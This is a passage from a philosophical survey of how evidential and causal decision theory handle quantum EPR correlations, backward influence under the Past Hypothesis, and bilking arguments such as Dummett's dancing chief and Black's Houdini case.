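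This result depends on the symmetry of her credences because, unlike in Newcomb's problem, neither option dominates the other. In the simplest model, the particles never carry YYY or NNN. CDT then recommends the bet if she becomes more than 60% confident that she will use settings 1 and 2 and thinks the other two pairs equally likely, because she will be confident enough that the lists suit those settings.

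It also matters that she sets the switches herself. If a technician had set them to 1 and 2 and told her so, the settings would be ordinary evidence about the list. She would be 75% confident that the readings will differ, and CDT would recommend the bet, as EDT does.

### Cavalcanti's game

Joseph Berkovitz proposed a quantum Newcomb problem in his 1995 doctoral thesis. His chooser believes in lists that are uncorrelated with her settings, but the experiments rule out such lists. In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014), Ahmed and Caulton therefore consider the case no more realistic than a story about a supernatural predictor.

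The physicist Eric Cavalcanti found Berkovitz's case only after writing his own paper, which is aimed at people who know about Bell's theorem. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, presents the argument as a game show. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red and a green button. Her friend Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane. Pressing a button releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. The host multiplies the two numbers from each pair of boxes, averages the products for each combination of colours, and works out

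F = rr + rg + gr − gg

Here rg is the average for the pairs in which Alice pressed red and Charlie pressed green, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can instead decline to play and take $1,000.

The host explains that each box already contains a red and a green marble with numbers on them. Call Alice's numbers a(r) and a(g), and Charlie's b(r) and b(g). For one pair of boxes, the formula is

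a(r) × (b(r) + b(g)) + a(g) × (b(r) − b(g))

Charlie's two numbers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total is therefore never more than 2. Yet nearly everyone who plays gets about 2.83 (2√2), the highest value quantum theory allows. According to the host, whatever numbered the marbles foresaw which buttons people would press. Nobody can check this, because opening a box destroys its marbles.

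Alice reasons as a causal decision theorist. The numbers are already on the marbles, and she cannot change them by pressing a button. If she holds her credences about them fixed while she considers different buttons, she expects F to be at most 2, so she takes the $1,000. A laboratory could run the same game with entangled particles instead of marbles.

Cavalcanti compares her with someone who faces a million closed boxes and an open one containing $1,000. This person may take one closed box, with or without the open one. If a reliable predictor expects them to leave the open box, he puts $1,000,000 in the closed box he expects them to take. Otherwise he puts it in a randomly chosen closed box. Under CDT, a closed box is worth a millionth of the prize, or $1, so the $1,000 is far more attractive.

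Whether CDT advises against the quantum game depends on what causes the correlations. Alice can use the quantum statistics and play if one particle influences the other at a distance, as in the de Broglie–Bohm theory, or if the choice of measurement influences the past. Cavalcanti thinks she must decline if superdeterminism is true or if the correlations have no cause.

He adds that a small credence in these last two possibilities is enough. Let ε be that credence. Alice's expected value for F is then at most

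2ε + 2.83 × (1 − ε)

With ε at 5%, this average is about 2.79, just short of the 2.8 she needs. But the same causal hypothesis is true of all the boxes, so she should be 95% confident that F will be about 2.83, which is above the threshold, and 5% confident that it will be 2 or less. Playing is therefore worth about $950,000 to her, and CDT recommends it. Cavalcanti can repair the argument by raising the payment for staying out instead of moving the threshold. If the host offers her $960,000 not to play, EDT recommends refusing and CDT recommends accepting.

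A referee asked whether such unlikely hypotheses deserve any weight, since people drink tea without worrying that it might destroy the universe. Cavalcanti replies that drinking tea is no more likely to destroy the universe than not drinking it, so the two worries cancel out. Superdeterminism at least has something in its favour, because it keeps all causal influence within the speed of light. If he is right, causal decision theorists who disagree about the causes behind quantum theory should bet differently, although no experiment could settle their disagreement.

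### Charlie's choice is not Alice's

Ahmed and Caulton agree with Cavalcanti's conclusion but reject his argument. He treats Charlie's buttons as if they were also Alice's act. From Alice's point of view they are part of the state of the world, and she may regard them as evidence about the marbles.

The numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose the marbles are correlated only with Charlie's buttons. In the boxes where he presses red, each of Alice's marbles has an 85% chance of having the same number as his. In the boxes where he presses green, her red marble has an 85% chance of matching his and her green one only a 15% chance. A chance of 85% gives an average product of about 0.71, and a chance of 15% gives about −0.71, so

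F = 0.71 + 0.71 + 0.71 − (−0.71) ≈ 2.83

None of this depends on what Alice does. She can hold the marbles and Charlie's buttons fixed, as CDT requires, and still expect to win the million. The limit of 2 applies only if Charlie's buttons are also uncorrelated with the marbles, and she has no reason to believe they are.

The argument is therefore sound only if one person chooses the settings on both sides. She cannot reproduce the timing of the 2015 experiment, because information about her decision could reach both receivers before either measurement. However, quantum theory predicts the same percentages whoever sets the switches, and nobody seriously expects them to change.

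### Three correlations without a cause

Ahmed and Caulton's chooser sets both receivers herself. They distinguish eight hypotheses about what lies behind the EPR correlations and argue that EDT and CDT conflict on three of them. Each of the three includes a correlation between things that do not affect each other:

| Hypothesis | What is correlated |
|---|---|
| Anticipating lists | The settings and the earlier state of the particles |
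| Linked readings | The two readings, even given both settings and everything about the particles |
| Distant settings | The reading on one receiver and the setting of the other |

If the hypothesis of anticipating lists is true, the chooser has no influence over the particles' earlier state. That state may have helped cause her choice, the state and the choice may have a common cause, or their correlation may have no cause.

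She now picks one of the three pairs of different settings and then bets on the readings:

| | Readings match | Readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a match | $2 | $0 |
| Bet on a difference | $0 | $1 |

Under the quantum statistics, a bet on a match is worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and a bet on a difference is worth 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, whichever pair she picks. EDT therefore recommends betting on a difference.

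CDT always endorses a bet on a match, whatever the chooser's credences about the lists. Let M be the largest of p₁₂, p₁₃ and p₂₃, and m the smallest. The best bet on a match is worth 2M dollars, and the best bet on a difference is worth 1 − m dollars. The three probabilities add up to at least 1, and the two besides m are no larger than M, so m is at least 1 − 2M, which means that 1 − m is at most 2M. The two bets can tie, but raising the prize for a match to $2.10 breaks every tie in favour of the match. By the quantum statistics, a bet on a match is then still worth only 52.5 cents.

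This reasoning assumes that she is certain of a match at equal settings. A causal decision theorist could deny this, on the ground that nothing at one receiver makes the other agree with it. Ahmed and Caulton therefore offer her a different bet, in which both switches are on 3 and she can pay 90 cents to win $1 if the readings match. EDT values the bet at 10 cents, because equal settings always give a match. If CDT has her use a probability of 85%, it values the bet at minus 5 cents. For any probability below 1, EDT and CDT disagree at some price. She can avoid all these conflicts only by being certain of a match at each of the three equal settings, but then EDT and CDT disagree about the bets on different settings.

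The other two hypotheses need an extra step, because they do not include lists. Ahmed and Caulton assume that CDT should use chances that reflect only causal influence. If nothing at one receiver influences the other, the chance of "yes" at A should not depend on B's reading or on B's setting. Suppose both switches are on 1, and let x be the chance of "yes" at A and y the chance of "yes" at B. The chance of a match is then

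xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

This equals 1 only if x and y are both 0 or both 1. The readings are certain to match at equal settings, so every chance must be 0 or 1, and a full set of such chances works like a list. The earlier proof then applies, and CDT again endorses a bet on a match.

Ahmed has publicly challenged any defender of CDT to play against him if they think the receivers are causally independent. If he bets on a difference and his opponent bets on a match, he can expect to be a dollar ahead after four turns each.

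### Small credences and many worlds

Most people who know about these hypotheses are unsure of them, so Ahmed and Caulton extend the argument to anyone who gives one of them any credence above zero. The prizes only need adjusting. Suppose that, in the simplest model, the chooser gives a credence of ε to anticipating lists and otherwise uses the quantum statistics. CDT then gives the readings at different settings a probability of a match of

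(1 − ε)/4 + ε/3 = 1/4 + ε/12

If ε is 10%, this is about 25.8%. Suppose the first bet pays $2.90 for a match and the second pays $1 for a difference. CDT values the first bet at 74.9 cents and the second at 74.2 cents, while EDT values them at 72.5 and 75 cents. So CDT recommends the first bet and EDT the second, even though she thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

Ahmed and Caulton concede that no many-worlds theory produces these conflicts. In such theories, the world divides when someone makes a measurement, and every possible reading occurs in some branch. Supporters of this view, called Everettians, argue that they can explain the Bell correlations without any influence at a distance, according to *Quantum Causality* (2025). In his 2014 book, Ahmed also doubted whether it is clear what any decision theory should recommend to a person whose equally real successors will see different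 results. However, the extended argument still applies to someone who is 90% confident in many worlds and assigns some of the remaining 10% to anticipating lists.

*Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* responds to the objection that bets prove little if they depend on an interpretation of quantum theory. It argues that Newcomb's problem has the same limitation, because EDT and CDT disagree about it only if we stipulate that the choice does not affect the past.

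### Whether the bets assume what the hypotheses deny

In their 2017 reply, Koberinski and colleagues argue that the causal decision theorist should use the quantum statistics. Her credence in a counterfactual such as "if I set the switches to 1 and 2, the readings would match" should equal the chance of a match given those settings. Experiments have established that this chance is 25%, so CDT recommends betting that the readings will differ.

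The main objection is to the step that turns chances into lists. Ahmed and Caulton assume that neither reading depends on the other, but supporters of linked readings believe the two are correlated even after everything else is taken into account. Ahmed and Caulton also assume that neither reading depends on the distant setting, which supporters of distant settings deny. Anyone who accepted both assumptions, and thought the settings independent of the particles, would have to expect the Bell inequality to hold, and so would bet against the experimental results under either EDT or CDT.

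Ahmed and Caulton anticipated this. They suggest that the chances relevant to CDT might vary from run to run and so differ from long-run frequencies. In Newcomb's problem, too, a correlation appears over many choosers although each choice is causally independent of the prediction. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows the chances to vary. If the chances in every run satisfy the inequality, so does their average. Over many runs, the frequencies should approach that average, provided the settings sample the runs fairly.

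The answer succeeds against the hypotheses of linked readings and distant settings. Ahmed and Caulton's varying chances can produce the observed frequencies only if the settings are correlated with the chances, and in that case they amount to anticipating lists. Schwarz reaches the same verdict for a different reason. He doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures causal influence. Suppose both switches are on 3 and the run is over, but the chooser has not seen the readings. Her bet does not affect them. If this lack of influence meant that the chance of a match was one half, it would be one half whether or not she bet, even though the displays already agree.

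In a theory where measurement makes the quantum state collapse at random, nothing about the particles settles the readings in advance, so the chooser has no list of predetermined readings to hold fixed. If she set the switches to 1 and 2, there would be a 75% chance that the collapse produced different readings. She can accept this and still treat the readings as causally isolated from each other.

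Lists that anticipate the settings are harder to dismiss. Koberinski and colleagues appeal to the Bell–Kochen–Specker theorem, which rules out giving every quantum property a definite value that does not depend on what else people measure. But the lists in this experiment cover only three settings. When the settings are going to be 1 and 2, the source can send YYN or NNY in a quarter of the runs, YNY or NYN in three eighths, and YNN or NYY in the remaining three eighths. With similar adjustments for the other pairs, the lists reproduce all the statistics. A list for a much larger set of measurements would conflict with the theorem, but a superdeterminist can say that particles need instructions only for the measurements that people will make.

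Koberinski and colleagues also deny that the experiment is a Newcomb problem, on the grounds that a chooser's acts are not evidence about the results. This is true if the states are "the readings match" and "the readings differ", since the probability of a match is 25% for any pair of different settings she picks. But under the hypothesis of anticipating lists, the lists are also states of the world, and the settings she picks are evidence about them.

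### Widening what counts as dependence

Koberinski and colleagues treat talk of causes as a stand-in for talk of physical dependence. They note that Gibbard and Harper did not use the name "causal decision theory" (CDT), which Lewis popularized. They think CDT should take account of every lawlike dependence in nature, including any that are not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines CDT more narrowly, in terms of a dependence on acts that is "causal rather than merely evidential".

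Taken literally, the wider principle supports much of the evidentialist's position. Determinism makes the link between Suzie's hand and the ancient past lawlike, so a theory that counted every lawlike dependence would recommend Bet 2 and imply that Schmidt's player should leave the £1,000. It would agree with EDT about the cases from classical physics but still differ over looser correlations, such as the one between a personality test and a choice of boxes.

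*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) openly accepts such a consequence. CDT normally assumes that a choice makes no difference to anything a light signal sent at that moment could not reach. The paper keeps CDT's counterfactuals but drops this assumption, so the past or a distant region might have been different if a person had chosen differently. Without the assumption, there is no general reason to hold the contents of Newcomb's boxes fixed.

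Koberinski and colleagues point out that common causes screen off ordinary correlations between causally separate events, but not quantum ones. A causal decision theorist could therefore adopt a narrower principle, ignoring any correlation that earlier causes screen off and relying on any lawlike correlation that they leave in place. She would take both of the personality tester's boxes, because the character that shaped her answers screens off the correlation. She would also take Bet 1 in Suzie's place, because the ancient state of the world settles whether P is true and what she does with her hand adds no further information. But she would use the quantum statistics if the readings are linked or depend on distant settings, because nothing would then screen off the correlation.

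This answers Ahmed and Caulton's argument against CDT on two of their three hypotheses without turning CDT into EDT. Price and Liu would still ask, as they do about ordinary causation, why the principle is the right one for choosing. If a causal decision theorist counts the quantum correlations as dependence only because betting against them loses money, she is using success at betting as her standard for dependence, and the evidentialist can ask why she doesn't apply the same standard to Newcomb's problem. Screening off at least gives her a test for dependence that she can state without mentioning bets.

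She could also try to keep the ordinary definition of CDT by calling every lawlike correlation causal. The philosopher Tim Maudlin holds that a correlation predicted by a theory always indicates a causal link or a common cause. Ahmed and Caulton reply that if "causal" just means "connected by law", the word explains nothing. A natural causal account would also be hard to find. *Quantum Causality* describes a 2015 result by Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens, who showed that even causal models that include influences at a distance need fine-tuning to explain the Bell correlations, meaning that their parts must balance exactly to give the observed statistics.

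A problem remains when the anticipating lists have a common cause with the chooser's settings. Under the narrower principle, she holds the lists fixed and bets on a match. She can defend herself as Lewis did. Whatever the list, at least one pair of settings would have given a match and won her $2, while no bet on a difference could have won more than $1. But she does not know which pair that is, and she picks it only a quarter of the time. Ahmed and Caulton think she should bet on a difference for the same statistical reason that people should take one box.

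Few physicists take such lists seriously, and Cavalcanti himself says that superdeterminism has "very low credibility in general". The lower a chooser's credence in it, the less she can lose by following CDT. In the simplest model, with a $1 prize for a difference, a chooser with credence ε loses at most ε/(3 + ε) dollars per round on average. That is 25 cents if she is certain of anticipating lists, about 3 cents if her credence is 10%, and a third of a cent if it is 1%.

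## Whether present choices influence the microscopic past

Superdeterminists have to suppose that something unusual correlates particles with people's later choices. In classical mechanics, such a correlation follows from the basic laws, which work equally well forward and backward in time. For example, the laws allow a rolling ball to stop and warm up, so they also allow a ball at rest to cool down and start rolling. The laws are also deterministic in both directions, so the exact state of the world at noon leads to only one future and could have come from only one past.

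Suppose a woman keeps her hand still at noon. To work out what would have happened if she had raised it, Loew (2016), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, starts with a state as much like the real one as possible apart from her decision, then applies the laws forwards and backwards in time. Because that state differs from the real one, its past differs too. Tomkow and Vihvelin conclude more generally that if the world had been different in any way at any time, it would have been different at every other time. Dorr also accepts this, whereas Lewis avoids it by allowing small miracles. The conclusion leaves open how much of the past would have been different, and whether that should affect what she chooses.

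### A beginning with low entropy

Without a further constraint, nearly everything would have been different. The reason is entropy, which on Boltzmann's account measures how many microstates fit a macrostate. Nearly all the microstates that fit a half-melted ice cube in warm water lead to a more melted one, which is why ice melts. But the laws work the same in reverse, so nearly all of these microstates also came from a more melted cube, as if the ice had formed by chance out of lukewarm water.

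In *Time and Chance*, Albert applies this reasoning to a photograph of himself at age five. Nearly all the microstates that fit the present macrostate lead back to a past in which the photograph came together by chance from paper, emulsion and dust, and no such boy existed. Other photographs and memories cannot show otherwise, because they belong to the same macrostate. Albert therefore adds the Past Hypothesis, a law that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. Another law gives equal weight to all the microstates that fit both this beginning and whatever else we know.

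He defends the Past Hypothesis by pointing to the predictions it makes possible. If someone digs up a decayed boot embroidered with an "N", the hypothesis makes the boot evidence for Napoleon and gives her some reason to expect another boot nearby. Without the hypothesis, the first boot is probably a fluke, and a second is extremely unlikely.

### What depends on a decision

Albert imagines that a chooser directly controls only a tiny part of the present, such as a region of her brain. In Loew's illustration, someone who once visited Paris decides whether to snap her fingers. Two present states that differ only in her decision, and are both compatible with the low-entropy beginning, contain the same memories, photographs and credit card receipts. Given that beginning, such records almost always come from a real visit, so she went to Paris in the history leading to each state. The future is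 not constrained in this way, because no law requires the universe to end in a particular macrostate and the present contains no comparable records of what is to come.

Keeping her present records the same fixes only the parts of the past that they record. Her receipts show that she bought dinner, but not where each molecule of the soup was. Since the two present states differ, some of these microscopic details must differ between their pasts.

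Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, turns this approach into a formula. The conditional "if I were to decide D, the probability of B would be x" is true when

P(B | M & D) = x

M is the macrostate of the whole world when the chooser decides. D is an event in the chooser's brain too small to show up in M, so M is compatible with more than one decision. The probability of B is calculated assuming the laws and the low-entropy beginning. If B is the visit to Paris, this probability is close to 1 for either decision. If B is a nuclear war and the chooser is President Nixon with his finger over the button, the probability differs greatly between the two decisions, because a tiny difference in his brain can grow into a movement and then into a war.

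Loewer accepts that if Nixon had pushed the button, the past would certainly have been different in some microscopic respects, but he denies that this gives anyone control over the past. He holds that control requires a correlation between deciding that something be so and its being so, and a reason to believe in that correlation. He finds it "immensely implausible" that any past microstate meets even the first requirement.

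He may be right about facts such as the position of one molecule, but it is easy to define a microscopic fact that is perfectly correlated with a decision. One example is the fact that yesterday's microstate was one of those that lead to Nixon pushing the button today. If determinism is true, Nixon pushes the button exactly when this fact holds, and he can know that without knowing any of the microstates in detail. Suzie's bet is on a proposition of this kind.

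### A bet on yesterday's particles

An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for choice. At noon yesterday, an ion in a woman's brain was to the left or right of some line, and no macroscopic trace shows which. Among the microstates that fit M and the low-entropy beginning, the ion was on the left in 60% of those in which she now decides to raise her hand, and in 40% of those in which she decides to lower it. She knows these figures. She will receive $10 if the ion was on the left, and another $1 if she lowers her hand.

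| | The ion was on the left | The ion was on the right |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | $10 | $0 |
| She lowers her hand | $11 | $1 |

EDT recommends raising it:

V(raise) = 0.6 × $10 = $6

V(lower) = 0.4 × $11 + 0.6 × $1 = $5

Ordinary CDT, with Lewis's small miracles, recommends that she lower her hand. A miracle just before her decision would leave yesterday's ion where it was, so lowering her hand is worth $1 more whatever her credence about the ion. Ahmed's verdicts on Suzie's bets rest on the same reasoning.

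Loewer's paper does not compare decision theories, so what CDT would recommend with his conditionals is an inference. A natural formula puts macrostates in the place of Lewis's dependency hypotheses:

U(A) = Σ P(M) × P(S | M & A) × u(A & S)

The sum covers every macrostate she considers possible and every state S. The probability that the ion was on the left is 60% or 40%, depending on her act, so this version of CDT, like EDT, values raising her hand at $6 and lowering it at $5. It also recommends Bet 2 to Suzie, whose bet is about an exact ancient microstate. It would recommend that Schmidt's player leave the £1,000 if the cheque is too small to belong to the macrostate.

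In the ordinary Newcomb problem, however, it recommends taking both boxes. Whether a closed box contains a million dollars is a macroscopic fact, so each macrostate M already settles it. EDT would weight the macrostates by P(M | A) instead of P(M), and so would recommend taking one box. Sandgren and Williamson's selective theory also recommends taking Bet 2 and both boxes, but it does so by excluding outcomes that would break the laws.

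When CDT uses Loewer's conditionals, its recommendation depends on the size of the hidden factor, which is hard to defend. Suppose a machine stores its prediction in the position of a single molecule, keeps no other record, and fills the box only after the person has chosen. This version of CDT then recommends taking one box. If the machine instead prints the same prediction on a sealed card, this version recommends taking two. Loewer uses the macrostate because he considers it a natural limit on the information people can get, but the chooser cannot read the sealed card either. He also admits that the notion of a macrostate is vague. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* similarly finds that the asymmetry of causation appears only when we describe the world coarsely.

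### Whether anyone could use the influence

To profit from the ion, somebody must find out where it was. If a macroscopic record already exists when the woman chooses, it belongs to M, and by Loewer's formula her decision makes no difference to where the ion was. If no record ever appears, nobody can settle the bet or discover the correlation. The remaining possibility is that a trace stays microscopic until she has chosen, and an instrument then magnifies it. Over many trials, such traces could reveal the correlation, and Albert's laws don't obviously exclude them.

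Adlam (2023), in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is Not Statistical*, objects that if only statistics prevented us from influencing the past, people skilled enough at handling particles should be able to do it. No experiment has clearly shown such an effect. She adds that a process that worked backwards in time would allow contradictions, because someone could reverse its output and use the result as the input that was supposed to have produced that output. Contradictions are impossible, not merely unlikely, so she wants a rule that excludes such processes altogether.

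This is a strong argument against sending messages to the past, but the bet on the ion doesn't require sending one. The ion's position helped lead to the decision, and each possible decision has a complete and consistent history. To produce a contradiction, someone would have to read the position before choosing and then make a choice inconsistent with it, and the reading would already be a record of the position.

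According to Loew, Albert's later work relies on ignorance when an event has left no trace. Suppose Atlantis existed but every macroscopic sign of it has gone. Nearly all the microstates that fit the present lead back to a world without Atlantis, so the real microstate is a rare exception. Now suppose a woman keeps her fingers still. If she had snapped them, the microstate would probably have been an ordinary one, and Atlantis would not have existed. But she cannot know that she is in this situation, or which choice goes with Atlantis having existed. On Loewer's formula, Atlantis is extremely improbable whichever decision she makes, so her decision makes no difference to it. Douglas Kutach's *The Asymmetry of Influence* allows that people can influence the past in several respectable senses, but holds that the practical impact of such influence differs critically from that of influence over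 the future.

Mathias Frisch describes a case that ignorance does not explain. A pianist is playing a piece in which a passage comes twice, with a different ending each time. She has lost her place and decides to play the second ending. She knows from experience that such decisions are reliable, so her decision is good evidence that she has already played the first ending. By stipulation, there are too few other records to settle whether she has. On Albert's account, what she played earlier therefore depends on what she decides now, and she knows that it does.

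Albert replies that she could not make money from this. If someone offers her a million dollars to have already played the first ending, and she plays the second for that reason, her decision is no longer evidence of where she is in the piece, so EDT doesn't recommend playing the second ending for the money either. Albert also argues that she cannot treat her decision as free if another person's decision could be a record of the same event, since the two decisions would then be correlated. Loew answers with the example of two experienced firefighters who leave a burning building because they notice the same subtle signs. Their decisions are correlated, but each is plainly in control.

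Loew mainly objects that such replies make the low-entropy beginning redundant. Without it, even Rome's existence could depend on whether someone snaps her fingers, since nearly any change to the present microstate would lead back to a past in which Rome's ruins formed by chance. She still could not control whether Rome existed, because she would not know how it depended on her fingers, and the slightest change in circumstances would end the dependence. Loew thinks this sensitivity also explains why the pianist cannot exploit her decision. Albert's own explanation assumes that people's reasons come before their decisions, which is one of the differences between past and future that he wanted to explain.

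A theory of choice, though, does need the low-entropy beginning. Suppose a woman who is certain that Rome existed is offered Gallow's two bets, where Bet A pays more if Rome existed and Bet B pays more if it did not. If the low-entropy beginning is not held fixed, Rome would almost certainly not have existed had she taken the other bet. CDT would therefore recommend Bet B, just as it recommended betting against the laws when Lewis's small miracles were allowed. If the low-entropy beginning is held fixed, the many records of Rome ensure that it existed whichever bet she takes, so she should take Bet A.

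### How much of the past is exposed

Frisch (2005), in *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis*, doubts that the constraint protects even the macroscopic past from the influence of present choices. The microstates that fit the present might have come from several low-entropy beginnings. Albert can answer that his law specifies one initial macrostate. But that macrostate can lead to many histories, so he still has to show that the present macrostate singles out the one that happened.

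Frisch also questions whether the future is as open as the account requires. Gas released into an empty container fills it despite any small change to its microstate, and once the walls of a room have absorbed the light from a lamp, it may make no macroscopic difference whether anyone switched the lamp on. Loewer needs instability only in the brain, where a tiny event can determine which way a hand moves. Frisch grants that if the past is macroscopically fixed and the future open, the asymmetry follows for decisions of this kind, but he denies that it follows for larger suppositions, such as that a billiard ball had not rolled into a pocket. Loewer evaluates many of those by tracing them back to an earlier decision or an event of similar size, and Frisch asks why events in the brain should have this special role.

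Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation*, raises a different problem about the macroscopic past. If Atlantis would depend on a finger because it left no records, so would every other unrecorded event. Suppose a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty and no record of it survives. By Albert's reasoning, a person who keeps her fingers today causes that splash. The past is full of such events, so backward causation would be extremely common.

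Stradis replies on Albert's behalf that records of an event spread out rather than disappear. The carp's splash makes a circular wave, the wave startles a dragonfly, and a frog eats the dragonfly. Later traces are less reliable, since a well-fed frog might have eaten a mosquito instead, but there are more of them. If each trace multiplies the odds of the splash by 1.01, about 700 independent traces will multiply them by 1,000. All of these traces would still exist if the person had moved her fingers, so the carp would still have splashed. Stradis claims only that events plausibly leave several records, and the argument also needs enough of the later traces to remain macroscopic.

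Stradis gives the same answer to Frisch's pianist and to an example from Fernandes's *Time, Flies, and Why We Can't Control the Past* (2023). An expert fly-swatter will receive a reward if a video shows that a fly passed her face a moment ago. Because she swats only when a fly has passed, swatting seems to secure the reward. Fernandes argues that the direction of deliberation explains why nobody can use such correlations to control the past. Stradis denies that the swat affects the fly's earlier path at all, since traces in the swatter's brain, the air currents and the light leaving the window already settle where the fly was. He accepts that backward causation is likely if we stipulate that no such traces exist, but adds that we usually couldn't tell when this was so.

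Stradis concedes that some microscopic events, such as the fall of a dust particle on Mars long ago, may leave too few records for his argument to work. He replies that such events rarely come up in ordinary talk about causes. But people can bet on them, and the ion's position is one such event. Even if scattered records rule out influence on the carp, the woman should still raise her hand according to CDT with Loewer's conditionals and lower it according to ordinary CDT.

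## What the chooser must not know about the hidden factor

The woman who bets on yesterday's ion can treat her choice as evidence of where the ion was only because she does not already know. If an instrument had shown her that it was on the left, she would be sure of $10 whatever she did, and under both EDT and CDT she should lower her hand for the extra dollar. The same holds for any hidden factor S, because once she is certain of S, P(S | A) is 1 for every act A open to her, and both theories give the outcomes the same weights.

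Advance knowledge can also destroy the correlation itself, because someone who knows the fact can choose the act that does not go with it.

### The chief who dances after the hunt

*Bringing About the Past* (Dummett 1964) describes a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt every second year. They travel for two days, hunt for two and travel home for two, and observers then report whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt is over after the fourth. He has evidence that dancing on the last two days matters. An earlier chief stopped after four days, with disastrous results, and both times illness made the present chief stop then, the men turned out to have been cowards.

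A visitor tells the chief that the men have already been brave or cowardly, so more dancing is either unnecessary or useless. This is the dominance argument, with the effort of dancing in place of the $1,000. Dummett points out that Londoners used the same reasoning during the war to stay out of air-raid shelters, saying that a bomb either was or wasn't going to kill them. Their argument is plainly bad, so an argument of the same form cannot show by its form alone that the chief is wasting his time. A causal decision theorist can answer that shelters affect who survives, whereas dancing does not affect a finished hunt. But this answer depends on the claim that dancing has no such effect, which the chief disputes.

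The visitor's better argument is that if dancing can cause the men to have been brave, it should work even when the chief already knows how they behaved. The chief could test this by waiting for a report of cowardice and then dancing. There is no parallel test for shelters, because a person cannot identify an occasion on which she will die in the raid without considering whether she intends to shelter.

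Dummett considers what might happen when the chief accepts the challenge:

| Result of the test | What the chief has to give up |
|---|---|
| He dances, and the men were cowards | The correlation, or some of it |
| His limbs will not move | The belief that he can dance if he chooses |
| He dances, and later learns that the observers lied | The belief that he knew how the men had behaved |

The chief therefore cannot believe all three of these claims without qualification: that his dancing is correlated with the men's bravery, that he is free to dance, and that he can find out beforehand whether they were brave, whatever he intends to do. He can weaken each belief a little instead of abandoning one. The correlation can fail a few times and still be useful. A snakebite or an enemy attack may stop him from dancing, but this wouldn't suggest that the men's cowardice stopped him unless such accidents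 were much more common after reports of cowardice. He may also sometimes discover that a report was false.

The chief could also say that the dance works only when he does not know what has already happened. Dummett rejects this reply because the chief's idea of a cause would then be too unlike ours for us to learn anything from it. The restriction is less of a problem for decision theory, because Newcomb's problem needs a correlation only among people who have not seen inside the box.

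Commentators disagree about whether Dummett made ignorance a condition. Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, argues that several of them wrongly attributed this view to him. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, takes him to restrict what the agent knows and argues that he didn't need to. Dummett's story somewhat supports Hasan, since the chief keeps dancing after bad reports. But this is sensible only if the chief stops treating those reports as certain.

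### Acting against Houdini

Philosophers call the visitor's strategy the bilking argument. Max Black gave a well-known version in 1956, which Garrett examines in *Max Black and Backwards Causation* (2022). In Black's example, Houdini announces how a penny will land one minute before someone tosses it, and he is always right. Black argues that this doesn't show that the toss causes the earlier announcement, because we could wait for Houdini to say "heads" and then try to make the coin land tails. If we succeed, Houdini is not always right. If something always stops us, his announcement must be influencing the coin, which is a strange kind of forward causation.

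Garrett answers that people might be able to make the coin land the other way but never do it. Black also objects that if someone prevents the toss, nothing is left to cause the announcement. Garrett suggests that preventing the toss might then be the cause, though he concedes that some people may find this hard to take seriously.

He also denies that keeping people ignorant of the announcement would help against Black, because a falling tree could prevent the toss just as well as a person who knew of it. That is a fair point about whether backward causation is possible, but ignorance matters more in a Newcomb problem. If a tree falls regardless of what Houdini said, it only reduces the number of tosses, and the remaining ones can still match his announcements. Someone has to respond to what he said to produce mismatches reliably.

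### How much a glimpse would change

The chooser's ignorance does not have to be complete. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, and that she gets a blurred glimpse of the closed box, which is also right 99% of the time. It seems to show money. If the predictor is just as accurate about people who have had a glimpse, and the errors in the glimpse do not depend on what she chooses, then

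P(full | one box & glimpse) = (0.99 × 0.99) / (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 99.99%

P(full | both boxes & glimpse) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 50%

Under EDT, taking one box is worth about $999,900 and taking both is worth $501,000, so leaving the $1,000 is still the better choice. Taking both becomes better under EDT only when the glimpse is wrong less often than about once in 99,000 times.

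The assumption about the predictor is demanding, though. Someone who takes both boxes whenever she glimpses money and one box whenever she does not will prove him wrong 99% of the time, whatever he puts in the box. For him to be 99% accurate about people who look, very few of them can behave this way.

### Positions that hide an influence

Physics can prevent bilking by making one side of a correlation inaccessible. The de Broglie–Bohm theory, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, similarly hides an influence. In this theory, every particle always has an exact position and is guided by a wave. When two particles are entangled, the setting of one receiver instantly affects the other particle at any distance. As Koberinski and colleagues explain, a chooser does not know the particles' exact state, so she has to average over all the states that fit her evidence. This averaging removes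 the distant influence from her credences.

A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how averaging can hide an influence. Each of 1,000 pairs starts in a "low" or "high" position, and the reading at receiver B depends on both that position and the setting at receiver A.

| | A is on setting 1 | A is on setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 low pairs | B shows "yes" | B shows "no" |
| 500 high pairs | B shows "no" | B shows "yes" |
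| All 1,000 pairs | 500 "yes" | 500 "yes" |

Changing the setting at A reverses every reading at B but leaves the total the same, so a person at B who cannot tell low pairs from high ones learns nothing about A.

Physicists call this restriction no-signalling: nobody can use entangled particles to send a message. In symbols,

P(reading at B | setting at B & setting at A) = P(reading at B | setting at B)

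The rule matters to bilking because, in relativity, people who could send messages faster than light in every direction could relay a report so that it arrived before it was sent. A chooser could then learn the result of her choice before making it.

In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, no-signalling holds only if the particles' positions follow the Born rule, the standard quantum formula for probabilities. Physicists call that distribution equilibrium. *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* notes that the theory also allows non-equilibrium states, which the physicist Antony Valentini has studied, and that an experimenter could in principle use them to signal. If 800 pairs in the example were low and 200 high, B would show "yes" 800 times with A on setting 1 and 200 times with A on setting 2, so a person at B could work out the setting at A from a long enough run.

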